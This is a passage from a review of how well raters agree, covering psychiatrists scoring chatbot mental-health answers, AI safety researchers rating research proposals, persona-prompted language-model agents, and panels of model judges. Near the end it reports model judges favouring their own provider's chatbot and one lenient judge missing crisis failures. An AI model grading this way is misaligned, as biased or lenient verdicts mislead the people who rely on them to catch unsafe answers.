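| Likelihood of harm | .161 | −.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | .186 | −.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | .204 | .067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | .204 | −.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | .256 | .062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
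| Practical next steps | .274 | .131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | .295 | .209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| All factors together | .269 | .147 | 4.19 | 3.76 | 3.64 |

Jafari and colleagues treat an ICC below .40 as poor, and the ICC for every factor was below that. The overall ICC of .269 means that only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the things scored. Even that slightly overstates how well the psychiatrists agreed. The ICCs for the eight factors average .21, and the overall ICC is probably higher because it also counts the psychiatrists' shared tendency to score some factors higher than others.

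Disagreement was among the highest for answers about suicide and self-harm. The researchers measured the average distance of an answer's three scores from their mean. It was .60 for suicidal thoughts, .57 for self-harm and .46 for ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement. Answers that might reinforce hallucinations divided the psychiatrists as much as those about suicide. For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 5 lie an average of .67 from their mean, and scores of 4, 4 and 5 lie an average of .44. The gap between suicide and ADHD is therefore modest, though statistically significant.

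### One score for almost everything

The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries and disclaimers, meaning how clearly an answer conveyed what a chatbot can't do and when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A mostly used 3, 4 and 5. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A scored 4.

Jafari and colleagues describe the negative alpha for this factor as disagreement worse than chance, in which one rater scored high when the others scored low. But a difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. Suppose one reviewer gives every answer a 4 and another gives every answer a 2. Their scores for the same answer always differ, while two scores picked at random from all the scores differ only about half the time. Alpha is therefore almost −1, even though the reviewers did not rank the answers in opposite orders.

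The version of the ICC in this study also counts differences in strictness as disagreement. A rough calculation from the published ICC, alpha and averages suggests that ignoring strictness would raise the ICC for boundaries from .087 to about .3, which is still poor but no worse than the other factors. Much of the exceptional disagreement on boundaries was therefore about how strictly to score, and less of it about which answers were better.

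The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher harm score means more harm or less. On the published rubric (the written scoring guide), a 5 for likelihood of harm means the answer contains nothing harmful. But in their discussion, Jafari and colleagues treat higher scores as signs of more harm, and conclude that Rater C saw the most. The rubric's direction is far more plausible, because otherwise averages of 4 to 4.8 would mean that all three psychiatrists thought most of the answers were likely to lead to harm. If 5 is the safest score, C saw the least harm but was the strictest about empathy and disclaimers. In that case, C was not a generally severe rater, and replacing C with someone milder would not have been an obvious remedy.

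The raters also did not judge the eight factors separately. Scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at .91, even though a severe harm can be very unlikely. Rater B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at .90, so B may have been scoring a general impression of each answer.

### How many psychiatrists would be enough?

A company could respond to poor agreement by hiring more raters and averaging their scores. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how reliable the average would be. Evans (2021), in *Spearman-Brown formula*, writes it out for questionnaires, where it predicts the effect of adding questions, but it works in the same way for raters. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has an ICC of:

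kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three raters with an r of .269, the formula gives .807 divided by 1.538, or .525, which matches the figure Jafari and colleagues report for the average of their three psychiatrists. If we set the formula equal to .80 and solve for k, the number of raters needed to reach that ICC is 4(1 − r) / r. That is about 11 psychiatrists for the overall scores, 21 for likelihood of harm, and 42 for boundaries.

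Few companies would pay 42 psychiatrists to read the same answer, and the number is itself uncertain. According to the glossary entry *Spearman-Brown formula*, the prediction assumes that a longer questionnaire would behave like the existing one, which is almost certainly untrue. Here, it assumes that the next 39 psychiatrists would disagree in the way these three did, which can't be known from the study. Rater C accounts for most of the gap on boundaries, since the averages for A and B were only .28 apart. If one psychiatrist in three scores as C did, 42 may be about right, but if it is one in thirty, a company would need far fewer. The narrow confidence interval around the overall ICC (.245 to .293) doesn't resolve this, because a study can precisely estimate how much three particular people disagree without showing how much psychiatrists in general do.

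A reliable average could still be a score that no psychiatrist would defend. If 28 people on a panel of 42 scored a typical answer 4 on boundaries, as Rater A often did, and 14 scored it 2, as Rater C did, the average would be 3.3. Another panel with the same mix would get nearly the same result. But on the rubric, a 3 describes an answer that has a partial disclaimer, such as "I'm not a doctor", and is still slightly too directive. None of the 42 would have judged the answer that way. The average also depends on whom the company happened to recruit. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 2.7.

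### Three outlooks or one unclear rule?

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that avoided active harm even if they did little good. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and thought a safe answer could still fail if it was so cold that the user closed the chat and never tried again. Rater C stressed culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot has no way to check how isolated its users are or whom they could turn to, C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly reminded users that it was an AI and not a professional.

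Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists disagreed because they were applying different, coherent clinical philosophies, and that averaging the scores hides a choice between those philosophies. They doubt that more training would have helped. Longer discussion could reveal the right answer only if there was one, and as Rater B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." More discussion might only have made the psychiatrists conform.

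This is only partly persuasive. People can usually give a coherent account of their scores afterwards. With one psychiatrist per outlook, we also can't separate the effect of the outlook from everything else about the person. Each psychiatrist scored each answer only once, so some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency.

The rubric suggests a simpler explanation for the boundaries scores. It describes a 2 as "No disclaimer; oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans", and a 4 as a clear statement of the chatbot's role that recommends professional care when needed. An answer that never mentions being an AI, offers no diagnosis and suggests seeing a doctor fits part of each description. Rater C based the score on the missing disclaimer, while Rater A thought it was enough that an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both were reasonable readings of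 a scale that combined two separate questions, and 90 minutes of training evidently hadn't settled which took priority.

A clearer rubric could ask separately whether the answer says it comes from an AI, whether it diagnoses or prescribes, and whether it refers the user to a professional. A and C would probably answer all three questions the same way. They might still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the company could decide that once, openly, instead of leaving it to each scorer. For boundaries, the unclear rule therefore seems to explain the numbers better, although a real difference of values lies behind it. It explains less about the other seven factors, where agreement was also poor.

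### What clearer rules have achieved

The best evidence that instructions matter comes from an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups, and all of them labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Agreement was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Kappa was .20 in the group that gave personal opinions, .15 in the group given a short definition of hate speech, and .78 in the group given detailed guidelines. Because the groups differed only by chance and by instructions, the guidelines must have caused most of the increase in agreement. By comparison, traits explained only about 2% of the variance when crowd raters scored harmful requests.

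The guidelines made people apply one view of hate speech consistently, but consistency doesn't make that view correct. Röttger and colleagues argue that anyone collecting labels should choose between surveying different beliefs and encoding a single one. The psychiatrists' study did neither fully, since it gave the raters a shared rubric but left them room to apply their own standards. Röttger and colleagues also recommend a varied group of raters even when everyone follows the same rules, because no guidelines cover every case.

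Clinicians can agree well about chatbots too. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six psychologists, counsellors and therapists rate 90 simulated conversations, some with users at risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation using a form with 30 specific items, and their agreement (alpha) was .77. The rubric separated suboptimal behaviour from potentially harmful behaviour, which the psychiatrists' scale had combined. Failing to disclose that the chatbot was an AI was "suboptimal" but unlikely to do harm, whereas diagnosing the user or giving out suicide methods had a high potential for harm.

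The comparison with the psychiatrists is imperfect because both the panel and the rubric were different. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also developed the test. They had intensive training and got feedback after every 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that a shared workplace may have inflated the clinicians' agreement. Even so, the three clinicians were not unanimous on about a quarter of the ratings, and the most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst.

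Smaller projects suggest that written rules can settle some disagreements between clinicians, but that some differences in values remain. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians marked messages from users of mental health chatbots. In the pilot, every disagreement on one of the checks came from two questions of definition, which one of the clinicians later settled in writing. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), ten clinicians rated chatbots' conversations with simulated teenagers. Two training sessions helped them apply the rubric, but they still found it hard to agree on how to balance different approaches to safety.

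A coarser scale can also hide disagreement. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026), three clinicians assessed 267 AI-generated responses. Their exact agreement was 96% after the researchers reduced the scores to "adequate" or "inadequate". That figure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so it would be high anyway if the clinicians rated nearly every response adequate.

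### Missing information

Both explanations leave out the psychiatrists' own complaint that they knew almost nothing about the user. The same answer might suit one patient and harm another, and Rater B pointed out that two raters may imagine different people.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a much larger study, suggests that physicians disagree more when they lack context. It analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether AI models' medical answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 13.2% of cases that involved no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% of cases where the conversation was vague or left out relevant facts. A company might therefore get more agreement by telling raters who the user is than by asking them to think harder about a difficult question.

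The same study suggests that changing the panel would do little to improve reliability. Some physicians were more lenient than others, but this accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. About 82% of the variation came from particular cases, including how individual physicians reacted to them, and from chance. Temperament could influence those reactions, but Borgohain and Mariathas had no data on it. They also warn that better rubrics alone won't remove most of the disagreement, since vague or missing information explained only about 3% of it and the wording of the criteria even less.

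None of these studies followed real patients, so they can't show whose judgement was best. Rater C may have been right that users need reminding that they are talking to an AI, or such reminders may put off people who have nowhere else to turn. A mixed panel can still reveal gaps in a rubric. Three psychiatrists who all thought like Rater A would probably have agreed much more, and the researchers might never have noticed that their rubric left open whether a chatbot must say it is an AI. A company could try out a new rubric on people with different outlooks, ask them to explain their largest disagreements, and rewrite the unclear rules before paying anyone to score thousands of answers.

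## AI safety researchers: their personalities and their agreement on proposals

The psychiatrists scored answers that chatbots had already given, but AI safety researchers often have to judge work that nobody has done yet, such as a plan for catching AI models that deceive their users. Their choices largely determine which dangers the field studies, so a blind spot they share could last for years. A company surveyed researchers' personalities in 2024, and in 2026 another team measured how much researchers agree about proposals, but nobody seems to have done both with the same people.

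### A personality survey from 2024

For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024), Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The three work for AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. They found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people discuss risks from advanced AI, and offered to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible participant. There seems to be no newer survey of alignment researchers' personalities, so the results may no longer describe the field.

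Respondents filled in questionnaires on the Big Five, moral values, risk-taking, self-control and a few other characteristics. They then rated how much they agreed with statements about alignment and guessed how other researchers would answer.

According to AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, the researchers scored higher on average than a general-population sample on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest gap for neuroticism. They scored slightly lower on agreeableness, but that difference wasn't significant. Most were under 30, and men outnumbered women by almost nine to one. About 55% called themselves progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative.

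The field therefore had few women and hardly any conservatives, at least among those who responded. This doesn't show that its members had similar temperaments. The published comparisons cover how high respondents scored on each trait, not how much their scores varied, but anyone could calculate the variation from the anonymised answers that AE Studio released.

### Compared with whom?

AE Studio's general-population sample was not very representative. Its figures came from Mastrascusa, Antunes and colleagues (2023), who tested short forms of a Big Five questionnaire in *Evaluating the complete (44-item), short (20-item) and ultra-short (10-item) versions*. They recruited 3,565 Brazilian adults, more than 70% of them women, through social media and university e-mails during the pandemic. A mostly male group of alignment researchers would probably differ from these people for reasons unrelated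 to alignment. The two groups' scores may also be on different scales, since the published Brazilian scores run from 0 to 5 even though respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

Surveys of effective altruists show how much the choice of comparison group matters. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, overlaps with the alignment field. AE Studio surveyed about 250 effective altruists and found that they, too, were more neurotic than the Brazilian sample. But in a separate 2018 survey, about 1,500 effective altruists took a ten-item personality test, and researchers compared them with people of the same age and sex. The men were less neurotic than other men their age.

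The questionnaire can also change the result. The 2018 test measured agreeableness with two items, "sympathetic, warm" and the reversed item "critical, quarrelsome". Many effective altruists agreed with both, which pulled their scores towards the midpoint. AE Studio's questionnaire had no reversed items for agreeableness, so the same people would have scored as very agreeable. This may be one reason AE Studio found effective altruists more agreeable than the 2018 survey did.

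People also chose whether to take part. One reader of AE Studio's results had abandoned the survey because it was too long, and suspected that it had mostly attracted junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the alignment respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. These figures are good evidence that the respondents were real researchers, but people who read forums and enjoy personality questionnaires may still differ in temperament from colleagues who do neither.

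### Traits and research opinions

Berg and colleagues also tested whether trait scores could predict researchers' opinions. They used a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees and combines their predictions. One tree might predict whether a person supports a pause in AI development by first splitting people by how highly they value liberty, then splitting each group by self-control, and so on. The program predicted opinions on various alignment questions significantly better than chance.

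More than 60% of the researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Liberty, meaning how much a person values individual freedom and resists government control, was the most useful score for predicting who did. A connection is plausible because governments would probably have to enforce a pause. But liberty is a moral value, not one of the Big Five traits, so the finding supports mixing people with different values more than it supports mixing people with different temperaments. Crowd raters' beliefs about the material also predicted their ratings better than their general traits did.

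Individual links are also easy to over-interpret, because one score will always predict the answers to a question best, even if none predicts them well. For example, AE Studio reports that people who were less patient about money were more likely to favour theoretical research (correlation .19, p = .03). The survey included at least twelve trait and value scales. Comparing these with only ten opinions would produce 120 correlations, about four of which would have a p-value of .03 or lower by chance alone. Berg and colleagues describe the work as exploratory and recommend repeating it with a narrower focus. In the 2018 survey, which was about twelve times as large, personality had only small associations with the causes that effective altruists wanted to prioritise.

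Disagreement can have simpler causes than personality, such as differences in knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 on their familiarity with safety research and how different arguments changed their views. People may also interpret the same question differently. One reader of CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* (2026), which had already gone to a panel of 15 alignment researchers, objected that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how he defined the terms. Another had changed an answer considerably after learning what the question meant.

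Even a firm link between traits and opinions wouldn't show that a mixed group is more accurate, because most of these opinions, such as support for a pause, have no known right answer. One exception is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive within five years. Most of the researchers did not expect it to. In 2029 we can check whether the anxious or the calm researchers came closer, if people agree on what counts as AGI.

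### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far safety researchers agree about which research is worth doing. They needed answers that experienced people would accept so they could test whether AI models can judge research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience through the MATS training programme and the Constellation research centre. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions about safety.

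Four researchers worked on each question. Each first scored the three proposals alone, from 1 (a typical idea from an AI model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher), and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores afterwards.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who hadn't heard the discussion. Researchers who chose at random would agree half the time.

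| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

The study's main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, compares all judgements before discussion with only the strongly held judgements afterwards. Across all judgements, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors confirmed that agreement was better than chance only after discussion and only when researchers were strongly confident.

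A correlation may give a better sense of how low 53% is. If two researchers' scores follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r, the chance that they agree on which of two proposals is better is:

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

Agreement of 53% therefore implies a correlation of only about .09 between two researchers' scores, while 68% implies about .54.

Discussion may still have helped the confident researchers, whose agreement rose from 59% to 68%. Averaging their original scores with their partners' gave only 57%, so they seem to have gained something from talking that averaging couldn't provide. However, the rise could easily be chance, since it is based on 70 judgements before discussion and 58 after. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58 and agreed with the other pair on 62% of them, compared with 59% for all of that researcher's judgements before discussion. The larger increases came from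 people with eight or fewer comparisons each.

Discussion could also have changed who felt confident. Someone who discovers that she misread a proposal may become less confident, and her judgement then drops out of the strong group. That would raise agreement within the group even if nobody's preferences improved. Knowing which judgements to trust would be useful to a review panel, but it is different from persuading people to make better ones.

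### From 68% to 77%

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and gave them scores at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 of the 9,045 possible pairs from the 135 proposals. On these, other researchers agreed with the chosen answer an estimated 77% of the time.

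Filtering can produce a figure like this without any change in how well people judge. Suppose two researchers compare 100 pairs of proposals. They agree 90% of the time on the 20 pairs where one proposal is clearly better and half the time on the other 80, so their overall agreement is 58%. If a filter keeps the 20 clear pairs and 10 of the others, agreement rises to 77%.

The 77% figure is also less certain than it looks. Most of the final pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and often no outside researcher had scored both. Baig and colleagues therefore took one outsider's score for each proposal and treated the two scores as one person's, which they think slightly underestimates agreement. Agreement was 83% among the pairs where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, but these were only 50 of the 92 pairs.

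Other choices lowered the agreement figure. Four popular or unpopular proposals each appeared in 21 to 40 pairs before Baig and colleagues applied the limit of ten. Agreement ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which extra pairs they dropped, and was about 70% without those four proposals. Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 answers. Baig and colleagues also used the same data to check that their filters raised agreement, which tends to make the result look better than it would with new proposals.

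The filtering is still appropriate, because a test needs questions that have defensible answers. But 53% is a better estimate than 77% of how often two safety researchers would agree about an ordinary batch of proposals.

### Would similar people agree more?

Before discussion, the ten researchers agreed on proposals hardly more often than they would have by chance, although all did experimental safety research, lived in the UK or the US and came through the same two organisations. Their similar careers evidently didn't lead them to favour the same proposals. Nobody measured their personalities, so they may have had very different temperaments, or temperament may have had little to do with their disagreements.

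The proposals themselves may have made agreement difficult. About 72% of all scores were a 2 or a 3, so researchers often had to choose between proposals they considered almost equally good. Two people with the same standards could easily rank such proposals differently. They might agree much more if some proposals were excellent and others very poor.

Low agreement also doesn't rule out shared blind spots. Comparing two proposals can't reveal an error that affects both equally. If all ten researchers overestimate how well experiments on today's models will apply to future ones, they may score every proposal one point too high, which would leave their rankings unchanged.

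Reviewers also can't disagree about ideas they never see. Claude Opus 4.6 started from 93 proposals by researchers at Anthropic, the non-profit Redwood Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The proposals all fell within three established areas of safety research. If the whole field neglects some kind of danger, the list probably lacked proposals about it.

Shared errors can also be hard to see because personal differences are so large. Suppose researchers' scores have a total variance of 10 units, with 1 from real differences in quality, 1 from errors that all researchers share, and 8 from personal taste and chance. Two researchers' scores would then have a correlation of .2, and the researchers would agree about which of two proposals is better 56% of the time.

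If a funder averages the scores of 100 such researchers, the 8 units of variance from their individual errors shrink to 0.08, but the 1 unit from their shared error remains. Two such panels would agree almost perfectly, with a correlation of .96 between their averages, yet nearly half of the variation in those averages would come from the shared error. The funder could reduce that error only by including people who don't make it.

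Researchers may also underestimate how varied their field already is. AE Studio's respondents thought most of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, but most did not. They were also more hopeful about alignment progress than they thought their colleagues were. People who wrongly think they are alone in their opinion may keep it to themselves.

### Who should join the field?

There is a reasonable case for recruiting different kinds of people. The researchers AE Studio surveyed generally thought that existing work did not cover the range of plausible approaches well, and more than 55% wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary. One respondent complained that the field was "dominated by computer scientists who don't know much about human nature", and others suggested bringing in psychologists, neuroscientists, lawyers and philosophers. These are mostly arguments for recruiting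 people with different knowledge rather than different personalities. Berg and colleagues suggest the field may also lack certain personalities, such as people who care more about beauty and new experiences than about abstract truth, but they didn't test whether such people would do better or different research.

The evidence about women is a little more direct. In AE Studio's sample, women were slightly less likely than men to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, and slightly less likely to think that researchers need a technical background. Because the sample was mostly men, that comparison includes only about a dozen women. Data on 719 applicants to MATS, which a MATS representative posted in reply to AE Studio, also showed differences in interests. Men were most overrepresented among applicants interested in how models work internally, and women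 among those interested in AI governance. Recruiting more women might therefore change which subjects the field studies. MATS had 4.6 male applicants for every woman for its winter 2023–24 programme and 2.6 for summer 2024, so the imbalance may already be shrinking.

Others put more weight on skill. Remarks in the 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* describe a shortage of talent, rather than money, as the main constraint on the field. One respondent thought attracting experienced people who could start and lead organisations was much more important than training more juniors.

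The reasons for disagreement in *TASTE* partly support this view. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time, better writing and more specialised reviewers would help with these problems, whatever the reviewers' personalities. Researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal and four to discuss it. Baig and colleagues recommend giving reviewers proposals closer to their own expertise.

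Temperament could play a larger part in the remaining disagreements. In 23% of cases, researchers had different expectations about how techniques or future models would behave, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, practicality and novelty. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project as a sensible first step, while her partner found it unoriginal, and they still disagreed at the end. A cautious person and an adventurous one might well disagree in this way, but so might two people who had worked on different kinds of project.

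Feedback seems more urgent than either kind of recruitment. In their written answers to AE Studio, researchers worried that the field was insular, relied too much on a few leading thinkers and had no objective way to measure progress. An unusual recruit can't correct a shared mistake if nobody can tell whether she is right. A funder could start by choosing a few proposals at random from those its reviewers disagree on, asking each reviewer to predict the results, and then funding the work. After enough projects were completed, the funder could see which reviewers judge proposals well and whether reviewers with different personalities make different mistakes.

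## Language models given personalities, and panels of model judges

Language models now do much of the grading that crowd raters and experts used to do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes this as standard practice. Adding a few sentences to a model's instructions can also give it a personality. A researcher can then run the same model repeatedly and change only the temperament it is told to adopt. Such experiments are hard to run with people, since a researcher can't make a calm pharmacist anxious while leaving her knowledge unchanged.

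### Simulated societies with mixed personalities

The largest experiment of this kind is TraitMix, which Bin Tareaf describes in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (September 2026). It consisted of 991 simulations of an online society, nearly all with 100 agents. Every agent in a society was a copy of the same language model, with instructions describing its level on each of the Big Five traits. Over 30 rounds, the agents posted about topics such as gun control, replied to each other and followed each other. They also gave their opinions privately, on a scale from −3 to +3.

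TraitMix varied trait level and trait spread separately, which researchers can rarely do with real teams. To test the effect of spread, Bin Tareaf kept the average of every trait at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and set the standard deviation to 0.05, 0.15 or 0.25.

To measure collective accuracy, Bin Tareaf had the agents privately estimate quantities that the World Bank publishes, then compared their average estimate with the true figure. The comparison used logarithms, so estimates ten times too high and ten times too low counted as equally wrong. Only six of the fourteen candidate questions were usable. The question about Kenya's population, for example, was unusable because every agent gave the same answer, so their personalities made no difference.

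A wider spread of personalities strongly increased the variety of opinions in a society, and its members argued with the opposing side more often. In the most uniform societies, about 4% of replies went to someone on the opposing side, compared with 16.5% in the baseline societies, which had moderate spread.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. In the spread experiment, accuracy correlated at .77 with how varied the agents' personalities were, but neither the most uniform nor the most varied societies differed significantly from the baseline. On a standardised scale, the uniform societies scored 0.74 below the baseline and the varied ones 0.05 below. The correlation therefore comes mostly from the uniform societies' low scores, and accuracy did not improve when the spread went from moderate to wide.

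One other society, whose trait levels and spread came from the questionnaire scores of about 320,000 people, was significantly less accurate than the baseline. This is weak evidence about the effect of spread, because the trait levels changed too. The paper also gives two different sizes for the deficit, 0.28 in the text and 0.92 in a table.

Bin Tareaf also found that societies with more replies between opposing sides were more accurate (a correlation of .41). Part of this correlation could be arithmetic, since by Page's identity more varied estimates tend to have a more accurate average. The correlation was still .24 after adjustment for the variety of estimates, individual accuracy and trait spread. Three other measures of division within a society were no longer linked to accuracy after the same adjustments.

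The surviving association doesn't show that argument made the agents more accurate. The agents barely changed their private estimates after discussion, and the correlation among societies with the same mix of personalities was only .11, which could be chance. Effects on accuracy also changed direction when Bin Tareaf altered details of the simulation, such as the shape of the network. In one of the other models tested, a wider spread of personalities didn't produce more varied opinions.

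### Disagreeable agents

Keluskar and colleagues tested smaller teams on practical tasks. Teams of three agents wrote software, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over a price. In the disagreeable teams, every agent's instructions described it as "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", among other things. An AI judge counted the milestones each software or research team reached.

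These adjectives describe hostility as well as low agreeableness. Keluskar and colleagues therefore tried a neutral version, in which agents were candid, independent-minded and sceptical of consensus. The average numbers of milestones were:

| Task and model | Ordinary team | Hostile wording | Neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
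| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Research, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Coding, Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |

Hostile wording seriously damaged research in three of the four models, but significantly reduced coding milestones only in Grok-3. In bargaining, it cut the rate of agreement to 1% or less. Keluskar and colleagues suggest that hostility affects coding less because a program has to follow strict rules however rudely the team members talk to each other. That is plausible, and would mean that a free-form risk assessment suffers more from hostility than a structured checklist. But the study used only five coding tasks, compared with fifteen for research, so a moderate decline in coding could easily have gone undetected.

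The neutral wording restored most of GPT-4o's research performance, so the hostile adjectives had caused much of its decline. Grok-3 and DeepSeek recovered little. The neutral wording also failed to produce useful sceptics. Disagreement made up about half of three models' contributions to the coding discussions with the hostile wording, but there was almost none with the neutral wording.

All members of these teams had the same personality, so the results concern the level of a trait, not diversity within a team. In a small pilot, Keluskar and colleagues put one hostile agent in an otherwise ordinary team and varied its position. They report that a team with the hostile agent in the lead position could match or slightly exceed the ordinary team's results. Their published averages don't support this, because the mixed team reached fewer milestones than the ordinary one in all 18 combinations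 of model, task and position. The hostile agent often did the least harm in the lead position, though. For GPT-4o's research teams, the average was 9.7 with the hostile agent first and 4.2 with it second.

### Nine models, about two independent votes

A company can form a panel from different models instead of giving one model several personalities. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the answer chosen by most of 100 people as correct.

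On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of .39. The variance formula for pooled judgements can be turned around to show how many independent judges a panel of n is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n at 9 and r at .39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. The company could not raise this figure above about 2.6 by adding more similar models. For human annotators, the figure was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset, so people's errors were much less alike.

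The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On another dataset, the best member did clearly better than the panel, with 84.2% against 77.7%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, which would almost never happen with independent judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a similar overlap. When a specialised grading model had confidently given a wrong answer, three language models gave the same wrong answer in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected.

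Choosing models from different companies makes a panel somewhat more accurate. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, the two most accurate three-model panels each combined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and panels with two models from one company did worse. But in *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

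A panel of identical models can also beat a single model. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), three copies of one model deliberated and scored 12 to 13 points higher than one copy alone. Experimenters therefore have to compare a mixed panel with an equally large panel of copies to show that the variety helps. Carro and colleagues made that comparison for debates, and their mixed panels benefited more from discussion.

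### Grading a model from the same company

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested whether the choice of judge changes how safe a medical chatbot appears. Afrasyab, a physician, took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would acknowledge the missing information or ask about it. Four models answered, and the same four then judged all the answers. They considered these percentages appropriate:

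| Model that answered | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.8 | Judged by Grok 4.3 | Judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

GPT-5.5 judged itself safe in 86% of cases, while Gemini judged it safe in 64%. It ranked second when it was the only judge and third when all four judges were used. The four-judge ranking stayed the same when Afrasyab removed any one judge.

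GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of other companies' models, so favouritism explains only part of its leniency towards itself. Adjusting for this general leniency reduced the advantage from 16 points to about 10, which was not significant for GPT-5.5 alone. Across all four models, judges favoured their own provider's model. Of the 24 ways to match four judges to four models, the true one produced the strongest association, which is the clearest result this test could give. But with one model per company, the test can't separate a preference for the provider from a preference for the model's own style.

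Using model judges from several providers doesn't correct an error that all the judges share. On a sample of 50 answers, the four judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The stricter clinician rejected about one in four of the answers that all four judges approved. The sample is small, and some of the shortened messages were still answerable, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the gap is a reason to have clinicians check some of the answers that a panel approves unanimously.

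### The judge that missed serious failures

Averaging can conceal dangerous answers if one judge is far more lenient than the rest. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had three models grade 3,000 chatbot messages from mental health, companionship and coaching conversations. Each judge marked these percentages of the relevant messages as failures:

| Type of failure | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
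|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of a crisis | 26.7 | 30.8 | 9.7 |
| Keeping appropriate boundaries | 28.6 | 19.5 | 5.4 |
| Safety of advice | 4.1 | 15.3 | 1.5 |

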